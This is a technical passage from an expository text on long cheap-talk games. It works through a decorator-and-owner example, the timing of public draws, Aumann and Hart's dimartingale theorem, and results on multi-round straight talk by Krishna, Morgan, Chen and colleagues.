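To prove it, take any equilibrium in which the sender gives two answers, m and then n. Let her send the pair (m, n) as one message instead, with the same probabilities for each type as before, and let the receiver respond to each pair with the same action as before. Each pair is as likely to come from each type as it was, so the receiver's posterior and best action are unchanged. The sender could already produce any pair, whatever her type, and she learned nothing between the two answers that could change her choice of n. The single message therefore lets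 her induce the same actions. If some type could now gain by sending a different pair, she could also have gained by giving those two answers in the original conversation, so it would not have been an equilibrium.

The argument holds for any number of answers, and the owner can speak between them, provided the decorator can predict his remarks from her own. The project description *collaborative research the art of conversation* notes that back-and-forth communication often yields no additional information, even when the decision-maker has information of his own.

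Chen and colleagues point out that the equivalence also holds in reverse, because the parties can spread any single report over several rounds. Each interval gets its own round, in which the types in that interval end the talk and all others continue with certainty. At a bias of 1/20, for example, the best single report has cuts at about 1.3 and 4.7 days. The owner could ask about the first cut in one round and the second in a later round, and he would learn exactly what a single three-way answer would have told him.

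The proof fails when there is a draw between the answers, because the draw helps only if the owner sometimes has to act without the second answer. To put everything into one message, the decorator would have to announce a plan, such as "more than two days and, if the talk goes on, less than four". The owner would then know her second answer even if the draw came up "stop", and he would book three nights instead of six. That would remove the risk that keeps her from exaggerating.

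### Drawing first

If the draw comes first, the decorator knows whether there will be a second question before she says anything. The result tells the owner nothing about the walls, so he still considers every length from zero to ten days equally likely. All that remains is talk without a draw, which by the merging argument is worth no more than a single report. At b = 1/10, a single report has only two equilibrium outcomes, the three-day report with a loss of 37/1200 and babbling with a loss of 100/1200. If the draw leads to the better one with probability q, the owner's expected loss is

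[37q + 100(1 − q)] / 1200

which is never below 37/1200.

The original pattern of answers breaks down when each party adjusts in turn to what the other is doing. Suppose the draw comes up "go on". The bookings are one, three and seven nights, so every decorator with a job of more than one day says "more than two days". The owner notices and cuts his shortest booking to half a night and his middle one to two and a half. Now only decorators with jobs of less than half a day say "less". After another round of adjustments the limit is under a fifth of a day, and after one more nobody says "less". The other two answers stay in use, and the line between them settles at three days.

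If the draw says "stop", the decorator chooses between one night and six, and the mistake is in the opposite direction. Decorators with jobs of up to two and a half days say "less". The owner adjusts, and the cutoff moves to two and three-quarter days, then also settles at three days. The owner and decorator end up with the best single report whatever the result of the draw.

This lowers the owner's loss from 0.0433 to 0.0308 after a "stop" and raises it from 0.0193 to 0.0308 after a "go on". Weighted by their probabilities of 4/9 and 5/9, the increase exceeds the decrease by 1/1200, which is exactly the gain from the original conversation.

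In some other games, a draw at the start is useful because it lets two parties who rank the equilibria differently choose one by chance. Forges notes that such lotteries make every average of two equilibrium payoffs achievable. The decorator and the owner don't need this kind of draw, because they rank all the equilibria alike before she sees the walls.

### Drawing last

Suppose the decorator and the owner make the draw only after she has given all her answers. If the owner's posterior has mean μ and variance v, a booking of y gives him an expected loss of v + (y − μ)². His only best choice is therefore μ, whatever the result of the draw.

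After the report "more than two days", for instance, the mean μ is six days. The two might agree to let a coin choose between five nights and seven, since the added risk would discourage exaggeration. But either booking is a day away from the mean, so the owner would ignore the coin and book six. The decorator can foresee this, so the coin doesn't discourage exaggeration.

In games with finitely many actions, the receiver may have several equally good ones, as in Salamanca's example, and a last draw could determine which he takes. But any action selected this way must already be a best action given what he has heard, so he can randomise privately with the same probabilities.

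The receiver would gain nothing for himself by randomising, since a single action is always enough to maximise his own payoff, as Forges and Koessler (2006) observe in *Long Persuasion Games*. His randomising matters because it can keep the sender indifferent between two messages or punish her for sending one she should not have sent.

### The shortest order that can gain

By these results, neighbouring answers merge into one answer, and neighbouring draws into one draw. A draw at the start only averages over what follows, and a draw at the end adds nothing that the receiver could not achieve by randomising alone. So with three steps or fewer, every order except answer, draw, answer reduces to a single report or an average of single reports. According to Forges, every type of sender in her 1984 example does better with answer, draw, answer than with any single report.

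The order of the questions matters too. Suppose the decorator first says whether the state is below or above some cut c, and the draw follows "below" instead of "above". The draw can matter only if a further report could split the range from 0 to c. Once the receiver knows that the state lies in a range of width w, the rest of the game is the standard model on a smaller scale, with a bias of b/w. A further report can split the range only if b/w is less than 1/4, so w must be more than 4b. Here w is c, so c must be above 0.4, or four days.

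The type at c wants the action c + 0.1. If she says "above", she gets (1 + c)/2, which is less than 0.2 from her ideal. If she says "below", the best she can get is c/2 after a stop and 3c/4 − 0.1 otherwise, both more than 0.3 from her ideal. Whatever the odds of the draw, she and the types just below her strictly prefer "above". The draw therefore has to come after the claim that the sender is tempted to make.

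The same calculation shows why the decorator's first answer has to be coarse. "More than two days" leaves a range of eight days, which is wide enough for a credible second answer. If her first answer left a range of four days or less, she would have no credible second answer for the draw to allow or prevent, and the draw would in effect come at the end. "Less than two days" is already that narrow, so no draw follows it. The owner could still ask her for more detail, but he couldn't rely on her reply.

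Forges and Koessler give an example with only two states, both equally likely, where the sender can also prove which state is true if she wishes. With a single message, she can get at most 2 in either state. In the longer conversation she gets 3:

1. She sends message *a* with probability 3/4 in state 1 and 1/4 in state 2, and otherwise sends *b*.
2. If she sends *b*, the receiver acts at once, and she gets 3 in either state.
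3. If she sends *a*, they toss a coin together. On heads the receiver acts, and she gets 4 in state 1 or 5 in state 2.
4. On tails she proves the state before he acts, and gets 2 in state 1 or 1 in state 2.

Message *a* is worth (4 + 2)/2 = 3 in state 1 and (5 + 1)/2 = 3 in state 2, the same as *b*, so she is willing to send the two messages with the required probabilities. If she sees the coin land before she sends her message, she prefers *a* in both states after heads and *b* in both after tails. Her message then carries no information, so the receiver picks an action that gives her 0. If she proved the state before the toss, he would choose his best action for that state however the coin landed. As in the decorator example, the coin toss works only if it comes after the vague message and before the precise one.

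### What the two must settle beforehand

The decorator can't weigh up her first answer without knowing the odds of the draw and what each answer leads to. The odds do not have to be 5/9. Suppose the first cut is at x instead of 0.2, and the second follows the usual rule. The type at x is then indifferent if the probability of going on is

p = 8(0.3 − x) / [3(0.6 − x)(1.4 − x)]

and the owner's expected loss works out at

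0.03 + (x − 0.2)²/12

| Chance that the talk goes on | First cut | Owner's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 days | 0.0308 |
| 0.33 | 2.5 days | 0.0302 |
| 0.56 | 2 days | 0.0300 |
| 0.71 | 1.5 days | 0.0302 |
| 0.82 | 1 day | 0.0308 |
| 0.95 | 0 days | 0.0333 |

Any chance between zero and 32/39 (about 82 per cent) does better than the single report, as long as both parties know the chance and adjust their answers and bookings to it. At 20/21 (about 95 per cent), the first cut reaches zero and nobody says "less".

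They must also fix the odds before the first answer, for the same reason that the owner can't run the draw himself.

Different first messages can also lead to different draws. At a bias of 0.2, Chen and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which both first messages lead to a draw, but the talk stops with a probability of about 9 per cent after one and 78 per cent after the other. The message with the 9 per cent probability means that the state is either below 0.02 or between 0.179 and 0.88, and the other message covers all remaining states. If the talk goes on, the sender says which of the two ranges left open by the first message contains the state. A coarse first message can therefore leave widely separated states possible, but the sender has to know in advance how likely the talk is to stop after each message.

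### A draw made early and sealed

The decorator's comparisons depend on when she learns the result of the draw, not on when the number is picked. When she gives her first answer, she knows the walls and the odds, and when she gives her second, she also knows the result. If the two make the draw on Monday and seal the result in an envelope, they can open it on Friday after her first answer, and the conversation works as before.

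They can prepare a joint lottery in the same way. Each writes a number from 0 to 8 on a card, seals it in an envelope and leaves it on the table, perhaps before the decorator has seen the flat. Knowing her own number doesn't help her, but they must not exchange envelopes, because if she opened his early, she would know the result before she spoke.

A partial leak does partial damage. Suppose the bookings stay at one, three, six and seven nights, but something leads the decorator to put the chance of going on at p. The type who is indifferent about her first answer is then at

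(25 − 21p) / (100 − 60p)

At p = 5/9 this is 0.2. If a hint raises her estimate to 2/3, the value falls to about 0.183, and decorators with jobs up to four hours short of two days say "more". If a hint lowers her estimate to 1/3, the value rises to 0.225, and those with jobs up to six hours over two days say "less".

The owner must not see the sealed result either, at least if he could prove it to the decorator. Suppose he alone looks inside the envelope and finds "stop". He would want to show her, because decorators with jobs of between two and two and a half days would then say "less", and once he adjusted his bookings his expected loss would fall from 0.0433 to 0.0365. But if he shows her every "stop", she will infer "go on" whenever he leaves the envelope closed, which has the same effect as making the draw in front of her at the start. Telling her without proof would not have this effect.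 She has no reason to believe him, because he would also gain if she believed "stop" when the result was "go on".

### What keeps the owner from asking again

After a stop, both parties would on average be better off if the decorator answered the second question. They can still leave it unanswered without a binding promise, as long as both expect her reply to be babble.

But the opposite expectation is just as self-fulfilling. If both expect the decorator to give a proper answer after a stop, she will give one and he will be right to use it. Either expectation is consistent with equilibrium, but the decorator's first answer is useful only if both expect babble after a stop.

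Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, raise a related objection. In their setting, an adviser and a decision-maker face a new, independent problem each time, and the decision-maker can threaten never to listen again after a lie. The threat is credible in the usual sense because babbling is an equilibrium, but when the time came to carry it out, both would rather start talking again. Kivinen and Kuzmics compare the threat to a parent telling a child that one lie will end all trust. Their theorem is about many cases and does not cover a single flat, but silence after a stop has the same weakness, since both parties would like to replace it.

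Applied strictly, this objection would also rule out the single report. Each interval in a single report is 4b wider than the one below it, so with two or more intervals the top one is more than 4b wide, and a further report could split it. After hearing "more than three days", the owner could ask whether the job takes more than four and a half. If the decorator expected that question, she would gain by exaggerating a three-day job, because "more" would then get her 3.75 nights when she wants four. The objection also rules out babbling whenever b is below 1/4, because the full range is then wider than 4b. Every equilibrium in Crawford and Sobel's example with a bias below 1/4 therefore relies on both parties treating the talk as finished when they could still gain by continuing.

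The longer conversation is nevertheless harder to protect. A deadline can protect the single report if the owner has to book as soon as he hears it. The longer conversation has to leave time for a second question in case the draw is "go on", so the owner also has that time when the draw is "stop".

Occasional lapses would do limited harm. The decorator cares about the total chance of a second question, whether from the draw or from the owner relenting. If both expect the owner to relent after one stop in four, a draw with a 5/9 chance of a second question gives a total chance of 2/3. They can bring the total back to 5/9 by lowering the chance in the draw to 11/27. Even if they leave the draw at 5/9 and adjust only the answers and bookings, the conversation beats the single report as long as the owner relents after fewer than about six stops in ten. However, he has the same reason to relent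 after every stop.

The two would not have to trust their expectations if an outside event ended the talk. *Cheap-Talk with Random Stopping* studies a model in which communication breaks off with a fixed probability in each period and the players must then act. If the first possible break comes just after the decorator's first answer and has a probability of 4/9, it can replace the draw. When talk breaks off there, the owner cannot ask again. He could still be tempted to ask again after her second answer, because "more than four days" leaves a range of six days, which is again wide enough to split. The two therefore also need a firm deadline at that point or a shared expectation that a third answer would be babble.

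## The general rule for what long talk can achieve

The decorator's conversation at a bias of 1/10 consists of an answer, a draw and another answer. In 2003, Aumann and Hart proved that longer conversations need no other kind of step if the game has finitely many states and actions and only one of the two parties has private information. The parties can then reach any outcome that talking allows by alternating disclosures with public draws. When the talk ends, they act as they would have without it if the receiver had started with the beliefs the talk produced.

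In the repeated games behind the theorem, Aumann, Maschler and Stearns studied equilibria in which the informed player sends one signal and then reveals nothing more. Forges recounts that they also found equilibria needing two stages of signalling, but left open what the full set of equilibria looks like. Hart (1985) answered that question in *Nonzero-Sum Two-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, using a model in which play never ends and only the players' long-run average payoffs count. Early actions therefore don't affect payoffs and can serve as messages. Aumann and Hart extended the result to conversation, in which the parties talk first and act once.

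Both parties may send a message in every round, and they do so at the same time. *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (2023) uses a similar model, in which a message sent in one round arrives at the start of the next.

### What can change at each step

Three quantities describe each point in a conversation: the receiver's posterior p, the sender's interim payoff x (her expected payoff in each state), and the receiver's expected payoff v.

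In a disclosure step, the sender's message depends on the state, so the posterior changes, but the indifference condition keeps her interim payoff fixed. In a lottery step, the parties make a joint draw, which can raise or lower each party's payoff but leaves the posterior fixed.

A small artificial game shows both kinds of step. There are two states, equally likely at first, and p is the probability of state 1. The receiver chooses one of the numbers 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. He loses the square of its distance from 1 in state 1 and from 0 in state 2, so his best choice is the number nearest to p. The sender's payoff depends on his choice and the state:

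| Receiver's choice | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's payoff in state 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Sender's payoff in state 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Without talk, the receiver chooses ½ and the sender gets 0. They can do better as follows:

1. The sender says "high" with probability ¾ in state 1 and ¼ in state 2, and otherwise says "low".
2. After "low", p is ¼ and the receiver chooses ¼. The sender gets 2 in state 1 and 3 in state 2.
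3. After "high", p is ¾ and they toss a coin together. On heads the receiver chooses ¾, and the sender gets 3 in state 1 and 5 in state 2.
4. On tails the sender names the state, and the receiver chooses 1 or 0 accordingly. She gets 1 in either state, and would get 0 if she lied.

"High" is worth (3 + 1)/2 = 2 in state 1 and (5 + 1)/2 = 3 in state 2. "Low" is worth the same, so she is willing to mix the two messages as required.

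No single report gives the sender more than 1.5 in state 1 or 2.5 in state 2. The report that reaches both figures moves the receiver's belief p to either 5/8 or 1/8, where he has two equally good choices. At 5/8 he chooses ½ or ¾ with equal probability, and at 1/8 he chooses ¼ with probability ¾ and 0 with probability ¼.

The receiver has less reason to welcome the longer conversation. It reduces his expected loss from 1/4 without talk to 9/64, but he would lose nothing if the sender named the state at the start, which is also an equilibrium. The theorem describes every outcome that talk can reach, and the parties may disagree about which is best.

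The table below follows the posterior and the interim payoff through the conversation.

| Point in the conversation | p | Sender in state 1 | Sender in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ½ | 2 | 3 |
| After "low" | ¼ | 2 | 3 |
| After "high" | ¾ | 2 | 3 |
| After "high" and heads | ¾ | 3 | 5 |
| After "high" and tails | ¾ | 1 | 1 |
| She names state 1 | 1 | 1 | 1* |
| She names state 2 | 0 | 1* | 1 |

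The two starred entries are fictitious. A sender who names state 1 when the state is 2 gets 0, but the table shows 1, her payoff from telling the truth. Hart allows such entries for any state that the receiver has ruled out, as long as they are at least as high as what a liar would really get. They let us treat a sender who strictly prefers the truth as if she were indifferent, so one rule covers every disclosure. The decorator's conversation would need many such entries, since only the type at each cut is actually indifferent.

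### The definition and the theorem

A martingale is a random process whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value. Posteriors always have this property, because if the receiver expected his belief to rise after the next message, he should already have raised it.

A dimartingale starting at (p, x, v) is a bounded sequence of random values p(t), x(t) and v(t), for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, such that:

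- p(0) = p, x(0) = x and v(0) = v;
- the expected value of (p(t+1), x(t+1), v(t+1)), given everything up to t, is (p(t), x(t), v(t));
- for each t, either p(t+1) = p(t) or x(t+1) = x(t).

The receiver's payoff v can change in both kinds of step. Hart's name for the process was "bi-martingale".

Aumann and Hart's theorem covers finite games with one informed party. When the receiver's initial belief is p, the payoffs x and v are possible in an equilibrium with long talk if and only if some dimartingale starts at (p, x, v) and converges, with probability 1, to an equilibrium of the game without talk. In that game, the receiver's initial belief is the posterior at which the process settles.

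The last condition in the definition limits the sender to disclosures she is willing to make. Hart remarks that without it, every average of equilibria without talk would qualify. In the example, we could then average the outcome after "low", where she gets 2 or 3, with the outcome after "high" and heads, where she gets 3 or 5. But a sender who knew that "high" always led to the better outcome would never say "low".

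### Why the theorem holds

The first half of the proof derives a dimartingale from an equilibrium conversation, and the second half constructs a conversation from a dimartingale.

The first half follows p, x and v through any equilibrium conversation. In *Non-Zero-Sum Two-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (1982), an early version of his paper, Hart explains how to do this in half-steps. When both parties act at once, he counts the informed player's move first and the other's second.

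The sender's half-step may change the posterior, but the indifference condition keeps her interim payoff fixed. If one message gave her a higher payoff, she could send it every time, and the receiver wouldn't notice because he expects to hear it some of the time. The receiver doesn't know the state, so his message can't depend on it, and his half-step may change the payoffs but not the posterior.

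For instance, when the two toss coins to see whether they match, nothing changes in the sender's half-step, because her call is unrelated to the state and the chance of a match is still one half. The payoffs change once the receiver's call settles whether the coins match.

All three quantities are expectations given what the parties have said so far, so together they form a martingale. They are also bounded, so by a standard theorem they converge. Once the posterior has settled, the sender will reveal nothing more about the state, and the parties must be playing an equilibrium of the game without talk.

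For the other half, the parties use the dimartingale as a script. Suppose the next step is a disclosure that should move the posterior to one of several values, where value s comes up with probability q(s) and assigns probability p(k, s) to state k. If the present probability of state k is p(k), the sender sends message s in state k with probability

q(s) × p(k, s) / p(k)

Bayes' rule then gives the required posteriors. In the example, the sender says "high" with overall probability ½, and hearing it should raise the probability of state 1 from ½ to ¾, so in state 1 she says it with probability ½ × ¾ ÷ ½ = ¾. For a lottery step, the sender and receiver make a joint draw with the odds in the script. At the end, they play the no-talk equilibrium that the process has reached.

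Neither party can gain by departing from the script. In a given state, the sender gets the same payoff from every message she is supposed to send, and no more from any other message. Neither party can change the odds of a joint draw, and the actions at the end are an equilibrium. Hart's repeated game also needs punishments, because the players act at every stage and one of them might deviate from the agreed actions. In cheap talk, the only detectable deviation before the end is an unexpected message, which the parties can treat as one of the expected ones. *Cheap-Talk with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* (Amitai, 1996) uses this device in a more general proof.

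Amitai also reports Aumann and Hart's result that two different messages are enough, however many the script calls for, because the sender can spell out a longer message over several rounds. Her interim payoff is the same whichever message she is spelling, so she has no reason to switch to another partway through.

### The theorem as a picture

Aumann and Hart (1986) had already worked out the geometry behind these processes in *Bi-Convexity and Bi-Martingales*. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. They call a set bi-convex if this holds whenever the two points share one of two coordinates, which here are the belief and the list of payoffs.

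With two states, we can picture the outcomes as points in a loaf of bread. Position along the loaf is the posterior p, from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right. Each slice is a flat graph, with the sender's payoff in state 1 measured across and her payoff in state 2 measured upwards. (The receiver's payoff needs another dimension, which we can leave out of the picture.)

The first step is to mark the equilibria without talk. In the example, the receiver's choice changes only at p = 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, so the marks form five straight rods running lengthwise. From left to right, the sender's payoffs in states 1 and 2 are (0, 1), (2, 3), (0, 0), (3, 5) and (1, 0). At each of the four changes, the receiver has two equally good choices, and mixing them adds marks along the line joining the two rods. The two end slices also contain the fictitious payoffs. At p = 1, the sender gets 1 in state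 1, and the entry for state 2 can be any number from 0 up. At p = 0, the sender gets 1 in state 2, and the entry for state 1 can be any number from 0 up.

We then enlarge the marked set in two ways. If two marked points have the same payoffs but lie in different slices, we mark the lengthwise line between them, which adds a disclosure. If two marked points lie in the same slice, we mark the line between them, which adds a lottery. We can repeat both operations as often as we like.

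We build the example's conversation by starting from its last step:

1. The point (1, 1) is marked in both end slices, so a lengthwise line at (1, 1) joins them. It passes through the slice at ¾ and corresponds to the sender naming the state.
2. In the slice at ¾, the points (1, 1) and (3, 5) are now both marked. Halfway between them is (2, 3), which corresponds to the coin toss.
3. The rod at (2, 3) passes through the slice at ¼. A lengthwise line joins it to the new point at ¾ and crosses the middle slice, where p = ½. This corresponds to the choice between "high" and "low".

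A single report can't reach (2, 3) in the middle slice, because the original marks include a point at (2, 3) to the left of the middle but none to the right. The lottery adds the missing point, which is possible only because the later disclosure has already put (1, 1) into the slice at ¾.

In the picture, consecutive answers merge into one because they are lengthwise moves along the same line, and consecutive draws merge because they stay within the same slice.

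Applying these operations any finite number of times gives outcomes that the parties can reach in a conversation of limited length. The di-span is the full set of points from which a dimartingale can reach the original marks. It may be larger than the set of these outcomes, because some conversations have no length limit fixed in advance.

To show that a point lies outside the di-span, we can look for a function of beliefs and payoffs that is convex along every lengthwise line and within every slice. The expected value of such a function never falls along a dimartingale. If the function is bounded, continuous on the original marks, and higher at some point than its upper limit over those marks, no conversation can reach that point. A simple case is the sender's average payoff over the two states, p times her payoff in state 1 plus (1 − p) times her payoff in state 2, which is linear in both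 directions. In the example, its highest value among the original marks is 3.75, on the rod at (3, 5) where p = 5/8, so no conversation can give her a higher average. The conversation above gives her 2.5. The bound is crude, and it can be hard to find a function that gives a sharp one.

### Using the theorem in practice

The di-span is hard to compute because every new line can make further lines possible, and the process need not finish after any fixed number of repetitions. By contrast, the outcomes that a mediator can achieve can be described, as Forges notes, by a finite list of linear inequalities.

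A related repeated game is also more tractable. *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* considers players who value earlier payoffs only slightly more than later ones. Every equilibrium payoff is then close to that of an equilibrium in which the informed player reveals information in only a bounded number of periods, and the resulting geometric description can be used for computation.

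The number of states adds to the difficulty. The theorem doesn't cover the decorator's original problem, because her job can last anywhere from zero to ten days. It would apply if jobs came only in whole days and the owner booked whole nights. With eleven states, though, a point in the picture would need ten coordinates for the belief and eleven for the sender's payoffs. The bound on the owner's loss in the uniform-quadratic model came from arguments specific to that model.

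### When both parties have private information

Suppose the owner also knows something the decorator doesn't, such as how much he can afford to spend on a room. Both now have something to disclose, and when they speak at the same time, both their beliefs can change at once.

The half-step argument fails when both parties have private information. With one informed party, a joint lottery with the same odds can replace the receiver's message because that message carries no information. This doesn't work for a message that reveals the owner's budget. The two parties can't simply take turns either, because whoever spoke second could adapt the message to what the other had just said.

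Amitai replaces dimartingales with what he calls admissible martingales. Each party's message still determines what the other believes about that party. But a party's expected payoff only has to be the same for each message it might send, averaged over what the other might say at the same moment. A dimartingale requires that payoff to stay fixed in every exchange where the party discloses something.

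He illustrates the averaging with two parties who have three messages each. The first party expects a payoff of 2, and the second sends its three messages with probabilities 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. One of the first party's messages leads to a payoff of −2, 7 or 0, depending on what the second says, and the average is −4/5 + 14/5 + 0 = 2. Its other two messages lead to different sets of payoffs that also average 2. The first party is therefore indifferent among its messages before hearing the second's, but would often regret its choice afterwards.

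With this change, the theorem has the same form as before. Payoffs are possible in equilibrium exactly when an admissible martingale leads from them to the equilibria without talk. But the size of the vocabulary now matters. Amitai proves that for every whole number n, some game has an equilibrium payoff that the parties can reach only with at least n different messages available. Spelling out a long message over several rounds no longer works in general, because each party would hear the beginning of the other's message before finishing their own.

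## How many rounds are needed

With a bias of at most 1/8, Krishna and Morgan's first conversation is the best possible, so the decorator never has to speak more than twice. (One sentence in the paper by Chen and colleagues calls this conversation the best for biases of at least 1/8, but their introduction shows that the inequality is a mistake.) With a larger bias, up to 1/√8 (about 0.354), Krishna and Morgan's second conversation applies instead, and longer ones can do slightly better. In some games with only two states, a conversation works only if it has no fixed maximum length.

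### Letting the middle types speak first

Suppose the decorator wants the owner away two days longer than the job needs, so that b = 1/5. The best single report then has its cut at one day, and the owner books half a night or five and a half. In Krishna and Morgan's second conversation, the decorator begins by saying whether the job is ordinary or extreme, where "extreme" means either very short or very long:

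1. If the job takes between about 1.4 and 9.7 days, she says "ordinary". The talk ends, and the owner books five and a half nights.
2. Otherwise she says "extreme", and they make a public draw.
3. With probability 0.41 the draw stops the talk, and the owner books 2.3 nights.
4. With probability 0.59 she says whether the job is short or long, and he books 0.7 nights or 9.8.

After a stop, a ten-day job gets fewer nights than a five-day job, so theorists call the equilibrium non-monotonic. The 2.3 nights booked are the owner's best guess, because a job outside the ordinary range is about four and a half times as likely to be short as long.

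To find the numbers, let x and z be the two cuts, λ the probability that the draw stops the talk, and m the average of the extreme states:

m = (x² + 1 − z²) / [2(x + 1 − z)]

The types at the two cuts must be indifferent between "ordinary" and "extreme". For the type at x this means

((z − x)/2 − b)² = λ(m − x − b)² + (1 − λ)(x/2 + b)²

and for the type at z

((z − x)/2 + b)² = λ(z + b − m)² + (1 − λ)((1 − z)/2 − b)²

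Two equations in three unknowns leave a range of solutions. At b = 1/5, the best solution for both parties has x ≈ 0.137, z ≈ 0.970 and λ ≈ 0.41. The decorator at the lower cut then expects a loss of about 0.047 from either answer, and the decorator at the upper cut expects a loss of about 0.38.

The owner's expected loss is 0.0569, compared with 0.0608 for the best single report. His typical error falls by about two hours, from 2.47 to 2.39 days.

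### Why the lowest type matters

Goltsman and colleagues showed that the loss of the lowest type determines the average loss of everybody else. Let L(θ) be the expected loss of the type at θ. Since each type could imitate her neighbours, L(θ) changes at the rate 2(θ + b − y(θ)), where y(θ) is the average action she gets. If we average this over all types, and use the fact that the receiver always chooses the mean of his posterior, we get

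receiver's expected loss = [b(1 − b) + L(0)] / 3

The loss is therefore smallest when the type at 0 gets her ideal action, b, for certain. She does in Krishna and Morgan's first conversation if the bias is below 1/8. If the bias is above 1/8, a mediator can guarantee her that action, but no conversation of limited length can.

At b = 1/5, a decorator with almost nothing to do would like the owner away for two nights. With a single report, she gets half a night, a loss of 0.0225. In the longer conversation, she gets either 0.7 nights or 2.3, and her expected loss falls to 0.0107. She can get 2.3 nights only because the owner can't tell her from the few decorators with very long jobs. Those decorators risk a booking that is far too short because they have a 59 per cent chance of nearly ten nights.

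The same calculation for other biases gives:

| Bias b | Types who say "ordinary" | Chance that the draw stops the talk | Loss, best single report | Loss, conversation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.21 to 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.0433 | 0.0430 | under 1% |
| 0.20 | 0.14 to 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.0608 | 0.0569 | 6% |
| 0.25 | 0.08 to 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.0833 | 0.0697 | 16% |
| 0.30 | 0.04 to 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.0833 | 0.0792 | 5% |

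At biases of 0.25 and 0.30, the best single report is babbling. The gain at 0.25 is much larger than any gain from the first conversation at smaller biases. The owner's typical error falls by about six hours.

Chen and colleagues explain why the construction ends at 1/√8. As the bias grows, the ordinary range swallows nearly everything, so x approaches 0, z approaches 1, and the action after "ordinary" approaches 1/2. Extreme jobs become very rare, but the action α after a stop can still lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because it depends only on the proportion of short to long jobs among them. The two indifference conditions become

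(1/2 − b)² = λ(α − b)² + (1 − λ)b²

(1/2 + b)² = λ(1 + b − α)² + (1 − λ)b²

and their solution has λ = 4b²/(1 − 4b²). At b = 1/√8 this reaches 1, so the draw would have to stop the talk every time.

The owner has a harder time accepting a stop in this conversation than in the first. If it stops after "extreme", his typical error is about three and a half days, and one more honest answer would cut that to about nine hours.

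### Adding more rounds

Chen and colleagues asked whether more than two answers would help at these intermediate biases. They studied what they call straight talk, in which the sender has two messages in each round, one of which ends the conversation. If she sends the other, a public draw with two possible results follows, and one of those results also ends the conversation. The talk can therefore continue along only one path. Single reports and both of Krishna and Morgan's conversations are examples of straight talk.

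For biases above 1/4, every informative straight-talk equilibrium starts with the middle types identifying themselves. In each later round, a slice of types does the same, always from the lower end of one of the two remaining groups. At b = 1/4, for example, one conversation with three answers goes as follows:

1. Decorators with jobs of between 0.78 and 9.7 days identify themselves, and the talk ends.
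2. A draw stops the talk with probability 0.54.
3. If it goes on, decorators with jobs of between 9.7 and 9.9 days identify themselves.
4. A second draw stops the talk with probability 0.006.
5. If it still goes on, the decorator says whether the job is shorter than 0.78 days or longer than 9.9.

When her turn comes in step 3, the decorator at 9.7 days would identify herself at once to avoid a very low booking if she knew that the second draw would stop the talk, but would wait and pass for someone with a longer job if she knew the talk would go on. At some odds between these two certainties, she is indifferent between identifying herself and waiting. At those odds, decorators with longer jobs prefer to wait, because the risk lowers every decorator's payoff by the same amount, while a higher average booking brings a larger benefit to a decorator whose ideal is further above it.

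The extra answer makes waiting slightly less attractive to the decorator at 9.7 days, because her booking is now based on a narrow slice of jobs rather than on all the longest ones. More long jobs therefore join the ordinary group, which raises that group's booking. Decorators with short jobs then find "ordinary" less attractive, so more of them say they are extreme, and the booking for short jobs rises too. That booking was too low for the lowest type, so she gains, and by the formula above everyone gains on average. Chen and colleagues call this account incomplete, because the odds of both draws also have to change.

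They prove that for biases between 1/8 and 1/√8, straight-talk equilibria of every length exist, and that the best one with t + 1 rounds beats all those with t or fewer. Above 1/√8, no informative straight talk ends in finite time. Their proof that an extra round helps starts from conversations in which all the later slices come from the upper group. They only conjecture that slices from the lower group never do better.

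In their calculations, even unlimited further rounds improve on Krishna and Morgan's second conversation by at most about 0.00003. For the owner, that reduces a typical error of two days or more by about a minute.

In this model, people with closer interests need a shorter conversation, even though they have more to tell each other. When the bias is below 1/8, two answers are enough for the best outcome. Above 1/8, however many rounds of straight talk they have, more rounds would still help.

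### The limit of many short rounds

Chen and colleagues study very long straight talk by replacing the rounds with a clock. The sender decides when to stop it, if ever, and a random event may stop it first. If she stops it, the receiver learns that her type is one that stops at that moment. If the random event stops it, he learns only that she would have waited longer.

In the equilibria studied, the ordinary types stop the clock at the start. The decorators with long jobs then identify themselves one at a time, from the shortest of these jobs to the longest, and each reveals the state exactly. Those with short jobs never stop the clock, and the owner can identify them as a group only if the random event never happens.

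The random event has to keep each decorator from waiting too long. By waiting until the type slightly above her would stop, the type at z gets a slightly higher action, which reduces her loss at the rate 2b. If the talk breaks off first, she gets a much lower action y, and her loss is (z + b − y)² instead of b². She is content to stop at her own moment if the talk breaks off at the rate

2b / [(z + b − y)² − b²]

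per unit of z. Chen and colleagues prove that straight talk with enough rounds comes as close as we like to any of these equilibria. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the best straight talk approaches the best of them.

These results all concern one kind of conversation, which excludes, for example, the equilibrium at a bias of 0.2 in which both first messages lead to a draw. Chen and colleagues conjecture that no two-round conversation of any kind beats Krishna and Morgan's, but say they don't know whether this holds for longer ones. At a bias of 0.2, the best conversation of limited length gives the owner a loss between 0.0533, which only a mediator can reach, and 0.0569.

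### The four frogs

In straight talk, an extra round adds a little to something that already works. Aumann and Hart found a figure that behaves differently, which game theorists know as the "four frogs". It consists of four points in a square with sides of length 1:

(1/3, 0), (0, 2/3), (2/3, 1) and (1, 1/3)

A conversation corresponds to a series of moves that each change only one coordinate, and it must end at one of the four points. No two of these points share a coordinate, so no horizontal or vertical line joins any pair. Building outwards from the end points, as we did with the loaf of bread, therefore adds no new points, however often we repeat it.

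But suppose we start inside the square, at (1/3, 1/3), and toss a fair coin for each move:

1. From (1/3, 1/3), move down to the end point (1/3, 0) or up to (1/3, 2/3).
2. From (1/3, 2/3), move left to the end point (0, 2/3) or right to (2/3, 2/3).
3. From (2/3, 2/3), move up to the end point (2/3, 1) or down to (2/3, 1/3).
4. From (2/3, 1/3), move right to the end point (1, 1/3) or left to (1/3, 1/3), and begin again.

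A fair coin decides each move, so every move must start halfway between its two possible destinations. Each move has a one-half chance of reaching an end point, so the process takes two moves on average, and the probability that it never ends is zero. However, there is no fixed number of moves within which it is certain to end.

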